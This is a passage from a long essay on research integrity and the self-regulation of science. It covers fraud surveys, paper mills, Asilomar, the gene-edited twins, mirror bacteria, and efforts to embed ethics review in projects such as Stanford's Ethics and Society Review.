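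Other researchers ask people what they would do in imagined situations. BEYOND, a European project, gave 634 researchers scenarios, such as a funder asking for changes to the results, and asked how far they agreed with each of four responses. Byrnes (2026), in *Are academic scientists honest?*, a critique of the project's report, says that participants reliably rejected the worst response, such as deleting the findings. But according to Byrnes, the project counted nearly everything else as "high integrity". In one scenario, this included removing a control variable that stood in the way of a finding and then looking for scientific arguments to justify the removal.

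Byrnes is right to object to that example. Choosing an analysis for its result is one of the main ways to produce a false positive, as Bishop's simulation of left-handedness showed. Participants' average ratings of the doubtful responses were close to "neither agree nor disagree", which suggests uncertainty more than enthusiasm. The project also tested whether short texts could improve people's answers. According to Byrnes, they did so in only one scenario, where participants read an instruction to consider the problem in different ways.

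Surveys like these can give a rough minimum for how many scientists commit fraud and show what tends to go with it. They can't show how many published papers are false, because one person may have invented a single number and another may have invented data throughout a career. They are also weak evidence about trends. Admissions fell over the years in the surveys Fanelli reviewed, while reports of fraud by colleagues did not, so he suspected that scientists had only become less willing to confess.

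### Why peer review and replication miss fraud

Official records show far less fraud than surveys do. Fanelli cites estimates that the US government had confirmed fraud by about one scientist in 10,000, or one in 100,000 by another count.

Peer reviewers read the paper but not the laboratory notebooks, so they can check whether the sample was large enough and whether the conclusions follow, but they usually have to assume that the experiment took place. Anyone who invents data can choose numbers that make the paper look sound. Polanyi expected reviewers to keep out frauds partly by rejecting implausible claims, but this works only against frauds who claim something surprising.

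Replication catches little fraud. If a psychologist invents a result that happens to be true, other researchers will repeat the experiment successfully, and her reputation will grow. If the result is false, their repeats will probably fail, but most honest results in the Open Science Collaboration's project also failed to reach significance when repeated. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Journals and funders also give scientists little reward for repeating experiments.

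People close to a scientist who cheats are often the first to notice. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel published invented data for years, some of it supposedly from experiments in schools. Three young researchers at his university reported him in 2011, and journals eventually retracted 58 of his papers. But many people in that position keep quiet. In the surveys Fanelli reviewed, someone took action in only about half of the alleged cases.

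Checking the raw records uncovers much more misconduct. The FDA routinely audited the data behind drug studies between 1977 and 1990 and judged 2% of the clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. That is 200 times the higher of the two rates of confirmed fraud. Drug investigators aren't typical scientists, but the gap is so large that much of it must come from how hard people looked.

Researchers also seem to respond to the prospect of being caught. In the Dutch survey, those who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had clearly lower odds of having fabricated or falsified anything. Each standard deviation increase in that belief multiplied the odds by about 0.6, compared with 0.79 for belief in scientific norms. Pressure to publish was associated with more questionable practices but had no clear link with fraud. These findings don't prove cause and effect, since honest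 people may have more faith in reviewers.

### Fraud as a business

Most of this research treats cheating as the work of individuals acting alone, but companies known as paper mills now produce fake or worthless papers in bulk and sell authorship of them. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports that more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles appeared over 20 years. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers and closed 19 journals after buying another publisher, Hindawi.

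Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, found that some journal editors were helping fraud. Because *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, they could look for editors who accepted later-retracted papers more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45, who made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group had sent most of their own submissions to one another.

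They also collected 32,786 articles that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of these articles published each year was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubles every 15 years. At those rates, suspect papers would increase tenfold in five years and all papers by about a quarter. Some of the growth may come from people searching harder. The total is also very uncertain. The New York Times (2025) reported the team's estimate that the true number may be 100 times what they had identified, or more than three million. That is about eight times the other estimate of 400,000.

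Richardson's essay on the study, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), explains fraud with a game that economists use. Five players have $10 each and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all five share it equally. If everyone pays in, each gets $15 back and gains $5. If one player keeps his $10, everyone gets $12 from the pot, so he gains $12 and the others gain $2.

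A player gains $7 by keeping his $10 whatever the others do, because each dollar he pays in returns only 30 cents to him. A fine could change this, but it has to allow for the chance of escape. If one cheat in four gets caught, the fine must be more than $28, almost three times what an honest player pays in. Richardson estimates that journals will retract only about one in four paper-mill products. Retraction is also a weak penalty if it comes years after the promotion that the paper helped to win.

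Paper mills can also avoid the penalties that exist. Databases punish bad journals by dropping them from their indexes, but each database drops fewer than 100 a year. Richardson followed an Indian company that advertised guaranteed publication in a list of journals. When a database dropped one, the company quickly replaced it with another. He also suspects that mills prefer fields where they can produce credible papers by changing a few details in a template. Such papers would easily pass Polanyi's test of plausibility.

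Faking papers is also getting cheaper. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, notes that text-generating programs are pushing the cost of a fraudulent paper towards zero, while peer review costs as much as ever. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, want authors to share their data so that others can find implausible patterns in it. This would help, but paper mills can learn to fake data too.

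Much of what we know about paper mills comes from independent investigators, some of them working scientists, who search papers for copied images and odd phrases. This is self-regulation at its best, but the investigators can't force a journal to act. The US National Academies planned to publish advice on corrections and retractions in November 2026, but paused the report, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*.

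### The pause on recombinant DNA

A much better-known case of scientists successfully controlling dangerous research involved recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 researchers could make recombinant DNA and copy it in bacteria fairly easily.

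In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary care, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the lab. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned similar advice into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following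 years, as tests showed the risks were smaller than people had feared.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda because they wanted agreement on safety within a few days. This probably made agreement possible. But in the same decade the Soviet Union, which had scientists at the conference, was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

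Critics also objected to who had been invited. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel listened to experts on both sides for months, then let the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The residents were able to judge the precautions even though, as Polanyi rightly argued, outsiders couldn't have made the discoveries.

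The rules had force because NIH could take money away. In 1980 a doctor named Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his own university's committee. NIH punished him, and he lost research money and his position as department head.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV needs to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from infecting an embryo. Some people are naturally resistant to HIV because part of this gene is missing. He failed to reproduce that mutation, and at least one of the girls had a mix of edited and unedited cells.

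Scientists had discussed this very experiment at an international meeting in Washington in 2015 and concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also ruled out such pregnancies but carried no serious penalty.

He told some other scientists about the plan. According to press investigations, he told Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, in 2016 and wrote to him in 2018 that the woman was pregnant. Quake had told him it was a bad idea and urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, another Stanford scientist, also tried to talk him out of it. When the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of He's companies, heard about the pregnancy from him, he replied that he would rather not be kept informed. Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice University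 in Texas, reportedly attended a meeting where the couples gave consent.

None of them told the public or the Chinese authorities. Stanford later cleared its own staff of wrongdoing. They had advised against the experiment, they had a duty to keep confidences, and there was no obvious body to tell. Quake also had reason to believe that a hospital committee had approved the work, because He Jiankui had told him so. A Chinese court later found that He had forged the approval.

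The court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China has since made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but only after the girls had been born. In 2025 professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. That year, American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique, though they promised not to use it until it was safe.

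### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the reversed forms, which the body breaks down slowly, so they could become long-lasting drugs. Some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from reversed molecules.

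In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Much of the immune system works by recognising and cutting up molecules of the usual shape, so it might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect one, and many predators couldn't digest it. It could perhaps live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, and spread through people, animals and crops. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They wanted researchers to stop working towards it, and funders to refuse to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

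Some of those who signed had been trying to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and gave it up. This speaks well for scientists' conscience. It also shows that outsiders can't easily spot such dangers, since no regulator had noticed this one before people who understood the chemistry pointed it out.

The warning is also an easy test of self-regulation, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so scientists give up little by promising not to. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 addressed the harder question of where research should stop. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It would help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of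 the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the dangers it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that countries had no agreed plan for dealing with it.

### When one laboratory is enough

The three cases differ in how much one scientist could gain by going ahead while others held back. As Merton observed, science gives most of its credit to whoever is first, so a scientist who waits may lose that credit to one who doesn't. The 1974 pause covered everyone and lasted months, and nobody fell behind rivals by observing it. He Jiankui told the Associated Press that he wanted to set an example as well as be first, and nobody could have been first by waiting for broad agreement in society.

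Dangerous research also differs from fraud because one faked paper does limited damage, but one escaped microbe could affect everyone. Suppose that each laboratory able to do a dangerous experiment has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, and that they all decide independently. With one laboratory, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 5%. With five it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and with 20 it is about 64%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A profession whose members are each right 95% of the time can still be almost certain to make a terrible mistake if enough of them can decide alone.

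A narrow group also tends to overlook problems its members don't have to live with. The biologists at Asilomar thought hard about bacteria escaping from a laboratory, where they would be the first to fall ill, but they set aside the question of biological weapons.

Self-regulation has worked when some scientists controlled something that others needed. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would no longer publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. Researchers had been free to register trials for years, but many hadn't. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the main American register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. The editors were insiders and no law required their policy, but researchers who ignored it couldn't publish in the journals they most wanted.

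### What each view makes of the failures

A defender of the constraint view can take He's experiment and the paper mills as proof that the limits should come from people with nothing to gain. Governments can audit data, license dangerous experiments and imprison offenders. This is reasonable, but outside control also depends on insiders. Regulators learned about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria from scientists, and they might have stopped He if any of the scientists who knew about his experiment had told them. A country's laws also stop at its border, as Cline understood.

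People who hold the integration view draw opposite conclusions from it. Some trust scientists more, because if moral judgement is part of good science, a well-trained scientist already has what a regulator would supply. Beecher thought roughly this. He Jiankui is a problem for them, because he had thought about ethics and even published a list of principles for editing embryos in the week of his announcement. They can answer that he was also a bad scientist, since he botched the edit and worked in secret, away from critics who could have told him so. But this judgement comes after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone identify the next such scientist.

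Others want to train scientists differently or check them more. There is little evidence that training works. Fanelli found little sign that researchers who had learned to recognise misconduct were less likely to commit it, and BEYOND's short texts hardly changed people's answers. *BEYOND Guidelines for Preventing and Addressing Research Misconduct* (Bernabe, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) recommends more reflective training, but also recommends that institutions evaluate that training and change the incentives and working conditions that encourage misconduct.

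Checking looks more promising, and for honesty it can be part of the scientific method. A laboratory that lets colleagues inspect a random sample of its raw data is testing its own reliability, as it does when it calibrates an instrument. Scientists are well placed to do these checks because they have the skill and are harmed most by other people's lies. Someone who sees ethics as a limit on science could accept the same audits but would want people other than scientists to run them.

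Dangerous research is different, because the people who would suffer most have no part in the work. Scientists have to explain the danger, since often nobody else can see it. But that doesn't mean they should decide how much risk other people must accept. The residents of Cambridge showed that ordinary people can help make that decision.

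## What happens when ethics is made part of a research project?

Ethics committees judge a plan before the work starts, and investigators look for fraud after a paper is published. Neither is usually in the laboratory during the research, when scientists make most of their decisions. Since about 1990, funders and universities have tried several ways of bringing ethics into that stage. Their experience bears on whether ethical deliberation should happen during research as well as before it.

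### The genome programme

The Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, funded research on ethics from its own budget. NIH set aside 3% of its genome money, and later 5%, to study the project's "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI). Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists used the money to study questions such as whether insurers would turn away people with genes that raise their risk of disease. Their work contributed to a 2008 law that forbids American health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information.

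The programme changed almost nothing in the daily work of people running sequencing machines. People in other departments wrote about what might follow once the sequence was known. Critics complained that the programme took the science as given and studied only its consequences. The sociologist Martyn Pickersgill makes a similar point about bioethics in general. *From 'Implications' to 'Dimensions'* (Pickersgill, 2012) argues that ethics is also a dimension of everyday laboratory work. For example, stem cell researchers use "spare" embryos, and somebody has to argue that an embryo is spare before anyone can experiment on it.

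In 1996 the American funders of the Human Genome Project, worried about donors' consent and privacy, told laboratories to collect new DNA from anonymous volunteers. The next year, one laboratory advertised for volunteers in a Buffalo newspaper. In 2024 the magazine Undark reported that the consent form had said no more than 10% of the sequence was expected to come from any one volunteer. One man's DNA supplied nearly three-quarters of the version published in 2001. The scientists made the practical choices that led to this after the volunteers had signed, so nobody could have caught the problem by reviewing the form.

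### Questions at the bench

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, wanted to address such choices while scientists were still making them. In the 2000s he began working inside an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado and developed a method called socio-technical integration research. In this method, a social scientist joins a laboratory and meets a researcher every week to talk through a decision the researcher is about to make, including the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes.

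Suppose an engineer has to choose a solvent and would normally compare price and purity. When the visitor asks what else matters, she may remember that one solvent is hard to dispose of, and when he asks about alternatives, she may think of one she hasn't tried. He is supposed to ask questions without giving advice, so that any values that come up are her own.

Fisher calls the resulting changes "midstream modulation" because they come after a project is funded and before it has a product. He divides them into stages. At first a social consideration affects the work without the researcher noticing. Then she notices it, and finally she may deliberately change what she does.

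Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, tried the method on five early-career researchers in a large German project on COVID-19. One dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four had weekly sessions for 12 weeks and answered the same interview questions before and after.

One participant, asked at the start about the social side of the work, mentioned the security of the building. At the end, the same person talked about owing something to the society that paid for the research. Another had regarded talking to the public as time lost from the laboratory but by the end was planning an exhibit for the institute's open day. Participants also made practical changes. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper so that more people could use it, and another divided project money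 differently within the group.

The results are modest and the design is weak. There was no comparison group, and after 12 weeks of questions about society most people can guess what answer the interviewer hopes for. The participant who became more positive about public engagement had also received kind feedback from the public, which might have caused the change without the sessions. Yaddanapudi and colleagues counted the plan for the open day as a deliberate change, although it was still only an intention. They asked participants to check their interpretations, but people may agree with a flattering account of their growth. Five participants is fairly typical for this method, so the earlier studies probably have similar limits.

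### A funding policy and its fate

The European Commission tried to do something similar for thousands of projects at once. It made "responsible research and innovation" a key term of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Scientists, companies and citizens were meant to work together during research so that its results suited society's needs. Officials translated this into headings such as ethics, public engagement, gender equality and open access to publications. Laboratories often had to add a section to the grant application and a task to the project plan.

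Bardone and Lind (2016), in *Towards a phronetic space for responsible research (and innovation)*, warn against turning responsibility into a technique. In what they call the technocratic approach, scientists decide how to reach a goal and ethicists tell them which rules they must not break. Bardone and Lind compare this approach to Nozick's side constraints and complain that it makes ethics an "add-on". They prefer to rely on *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. On this view, researchers learn through training and experience to judge particular situations, and they can't cleanly separate the technical and moral parts of a judgment.

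This resembles Beecher's faith in the conscientious investigator and has the same weakness, since outsiders can't easily tell who has practical wisdom. A funder that has to treat thousands of applicants fairly will prefer things it can check. In 2020 Peter Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* that the Commission had promoted responsible research in principle but implemented it poorly. The next programme, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 without a separate section for science and society, and the phrase largely disappeared from it. Some of the parts survived as ordinary conditions of funding, including open access and gender equality plans, which are among the easiest for an official to check.

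### The ethicist as a colleague

In embedded ethics, ethicists join the research team for the length of a project. They go to its meetings, watch people work, answer questions as they come up and often do research of their own.

Paleri and Hens (2026), in *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology*, look back on four years in POSSIBL, a consortium of laboratories that redesign living things or build new biological parts. They found that formal meetings weren't enough to create trust or produce useful discussion. Conversations over lunch and in corridors helped more, because the scientists came to see the ethicist as someone who shared their problems. But a single ethicist couldn't be in all the laboratories all the time, and Paleri and Hens doubt that anyone would pay for one in each.

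Paleri and Hens also wanted scientists to ask early on who would be affected by their work. Their example is artemisinin, a malaria drug that farmers extract from sweet wormwood. Synthetic biologists found a way to make it with engineered yeast, which they say disrupted the farmers' livelihoods. The effect is less clear, because by 2015 the plant-based drug was so cheap that Sanofi, the company making the new version, had stopped production. Farmers did have reason to worry, but an ethicist in the laboratory would have struggled to predict what happened.

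The benefits are easier to see when ethicists can reach the people affected. Sugarman and Bredenoord (2020), in *Real‐time ethics engagement in biomedical research*, describe two long collaborations. When doctors began storing umbilical cord blood for transplants, ethicists held focus groups with pregnant women and used what they learned to design the consent process for a public blood bank. They then surveyed donors to see how well it worked. In Utrecht, ethicists worked with scientists who use cells from patients with cystic fibrosis to grow organoids, tiny pieces of organ-like tissue. The ethicists interviewed 26 patients and parents, who felt that the organoids were both closely and distantly related to them. This matters when deciding whether a company may sell the tissue.

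Ethicists who observe a research project can find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes a project on brain implants in which ethicists studied how researchers and patients interacted. They noticed that it was unclear what would happen to patients when a trial ended, including who would maintain the implants, and concluded that such trials need exit plans.

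Some questions that embedded ethicists raise are about the scientific reasoning itself. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (Bak, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4D PICTURE, a European project to build software that helps cancer patients choose a treatment. Its ethicists talked with the researchers about each part of the project and listed 13 ethical challenges. One of these, an instance of Rudner's argument from inductive risk, was that anyone who builds a model to predict risk has to decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed cases.

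Another challenge was deciding which facts a model should use. Bak and colleagues imagine a model that predicts quality of life after a stroke. People in poor neighbourhoods do worse on average, so adding postcodes might make the predictions more accurate. A health service could use those predictions to send more support to poor neighbourhoods, but a hospital could also use them to decide that people who live there aren't worth treating. Someone who wants to keep moral values out of scientific reasoning can reply that the scientists should build the most accurate model and somebody else should regulate its use. That is a good reply if somebody does regulate it. The builders are well placed to know whether anyone will, and if not, they can still leave postcodes out.

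### No review, no money

Stanford University began a different experiment, the Ethics and Society Review, in 2020. It deals with harm to society, which American ethics committees must largely leave out of their decisions. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the review covered grants from a large AI institute at the university and researchers couldn't receive their money until they had completed it.

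Applicants write a page or more on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and must say what they will do about those risks. The organisers added the second requirement after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. After the institute picks the projects it wants to fund, at least two professors read each one, usually one from a nearby field and one from a more distant field, such as philosophy or history. If they have concerns, they ask the researchers to respond.

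One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of their aims, and promised to work with experts on fairness in education. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, so the researchers promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room.

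That year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panellists raised a risk the researchers hadn't mentioned.

The organisers then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project. The estimate is rough because there were so few replies, and *Ethics and Society Review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the respondents said they would go through the review again, though some only if they had to.

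The interviews give a more cautious picture:

| What 16 interviewed researchers said about their project's design | Number |
|---|---|
| They could name something concrete that had changed | 4 |
| They expected the review to shape the project, but it was too early to say how | 6 |
| Nothing had changed | 5 |
| The review came too late, because they had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four changes were significant. One team that had planned to study well-being in buildings considered making privacy its main research question instead. About one researcher in four could point to a definite change, less than half the share who felt influenced. Both figures are self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grant partly because of the review.

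The AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) and the review's organisers told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that the review had continued, covering more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. The most common concern was bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse, in 61%. In one case, researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples on the review's form led them to realise that someone could use the software to design poisons. They consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel for help. The panel then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

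### A paragraph at the end of the paper

Also in 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was theoretical could write that it didn't apply. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

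| Subject of paper | Authors who opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Most authors wrote a broader impact statement, including three-quarters of the theorists, who were allowed not to. But the average statement was one short paragraph. Statements used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues note that this count is crude, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But it fits the findings of *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of 300 statements, which found that some authors left out harms or denied that there were any.

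The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. The statements in some other papers consisted only of the words "Not applicable". In a separate survey, the great majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half said they had spent less than one.

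The conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Most of the checklist was about good scientific practice, but it included a question on whether the authors had discussed possible harms. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though authors got one extra page. The conference has kept a checklist since then, and by 2024 authors had to submit it with the paper, but they could still answer the question on social impact with "not applicable".

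Ashurst and colleagues blame weak incentives and vague instructions, since nobody required the statements to be good. Timing was at least as big a problem. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, so even a thoughtful statement could only affect their next project. Stanford's panel reached researchers while they could still change their plans, although even that was too late for one of those interviewed.

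### Too close to object

An ethicist who depends on a project for her salary, and on its scientists for access, may find it hard to tell them to stop. The daily contact that Paleri and Hens valued makes this worse, because it is harder to condemn the work of people she knows well. Pickersgill reports that some sociologists already think bioethicists are too close to science and accuse them of lending respectability to controversial projects. Friendly conversation may not change what scientists do. He Jiankui had several long talks with the Stanford ethicist William Hurlbut before the gene-edited twins were born, and went ahead anyway.

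Sugarman and Bredenoord recognise that ethicists might become "window dressing" for research that others think wrong. They recommend that ethicists disclose who pays them, and that people from outside the project sometimes help to write or review their advice. The university, rather than the laboratory, could also pay the ethicist, so that the laboratory couldn't dismiss her. These measures help, but none lets her stop an experiment, so she can't replace the committee that can. She may notice things that the committee would never see, but this is useful only if she is free to report them.

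Ethics review is most likely to become public relations when a company or university advertises the process and nobody publishes the results. Stanford's panel supported all of its first 41 projects, which could mean that it improved the doubtful ones or that it would have passed anything. Bernstein and colleagues published examples of the panel's questions and the researchers' promises, so readers can judge the questions. In one case, a team developing sensors to detect stress at work promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore those papers.

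Bak and colleagues admit another danger in their approach. An ethicist who spends her time on a project's practical problems may never ask whether the project should exist, or who gains power from it. They mention the growing influence of large technology companies on health care, a problem that no one can solve by improving a single piece of software. They also acknowledge that by concentrating on a European project they said little about poor countries, which may lack the data to build such tools. They suggest having an outside ethicist check the list of challenges.

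The questions a project's members don't ask are often ones they have no authority to answer. A team building cancer software can't decide how much influence technology companies should have over hospitals, but parliaments and funders can. Ordinary people can also take part in such decisions, as the residents of Cambridge did with recombinant DNA. But scientists and ethicists inside these projects may be the first to see what is happening, so it matters that they can speak publicly about it.

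### What it costs

Sugarman and Bredenoord say that in their experience ethics work takes only a small fraction of most scientific projects' budgets, though finding the money can take a long time. The cost depends on how closely the ethicist works with each laboratory. Suppose a consortium has ten laboratories with six researchers in each. One ethicist adds about 2% to the number of salaries, but she can give each laboratory only half a day a week. An ethicist in every laboratory would add about 17%.

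Making ethics part of a project also takes up scientists' time. *Left to their own devices* describes a team of six students from Sheffield who entered a synthetic biology competition in 2010. Social scientists followed the team for ten months, and together they spent several hours a week on exercises about how the project was developing. Students may learn a lot from that, but a researcher on a two-year contract might reasonably refuse.

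Stanford's researchers didn't seem to resent the time the ethics review took. Michael Bernstein says in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected them to complain about red tape. The form was short, and the panel asked for more only when a project worried its members. The burden falls mainly on the professors who read the proposals, and Stanford HAI warns that such reviews take time and expertise.

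### What a good test would measure

None of these studies shows that building ethics into a project makes it turn out better. Some projects change for ethical reasons without any formal process. Leonel da Silva, Blasimme and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Molecular Systems Engineering Scientists Frame the Ethics of Their Research?*, interviewed a professor whose laboratory needed beating heart cells for tiny robots. The best cells came from newborn rats, but a student refused to kill the rats, and the laboratory switched to other cells. A test of built-in ethics therefore needs a comparison group to show how often scientists would have changed their plans anyway.

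Stanford, or a university like it, could run a randomized trial of ethics review. Half of the projects that a funder wants to support, chosen at random, would go through the review, and the others would get their money straight away. The second group would be treated no worse than researchers at most universities, which have no such review. Suppose that 25% of the reviewed projects made a definite change to reduce some harm, as in the Stanford interviews, and that 10% of the others did so unprompted. By the formula used earlier for clinical trials, the trial would need about 100 projects in each group. Stanford reviewed more than 160 in its first few years, so two universities could finish the trial in a reasonable time.

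Independent experts who don't know which projects went through the review could compare each project's original plan with what the team had done two years later. They could record whether the researchers kept their promises and whether the changes made harm less likely. For the AI tutors, they could check how the software treated the students most likely to drop out. The organisers shouldn't rely on asking researchers whether they felt influenced.

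Counting actual harms would be much harder. Most research never leads to a product, and a serious misuse may come decades later or not at all. A test of this size could show that scientists had taken precautions, but not that the precautions worked. Embedded ethicists could partly make up for this by following the few projects that do reach the public.

The experts should also judge the quality of the science, because ethics might improve it, harm it or have no effect. A tutor that stops helping struggling students is unfair and also fails to do what its designers wanted, so the panel's question concerned both fairness and the quality of the work. But a team might drop a useful measurement to avoid an argument with the panel. If the experts found that such losses were common, supporters of the review would have to weigh them against the harm it prevented.
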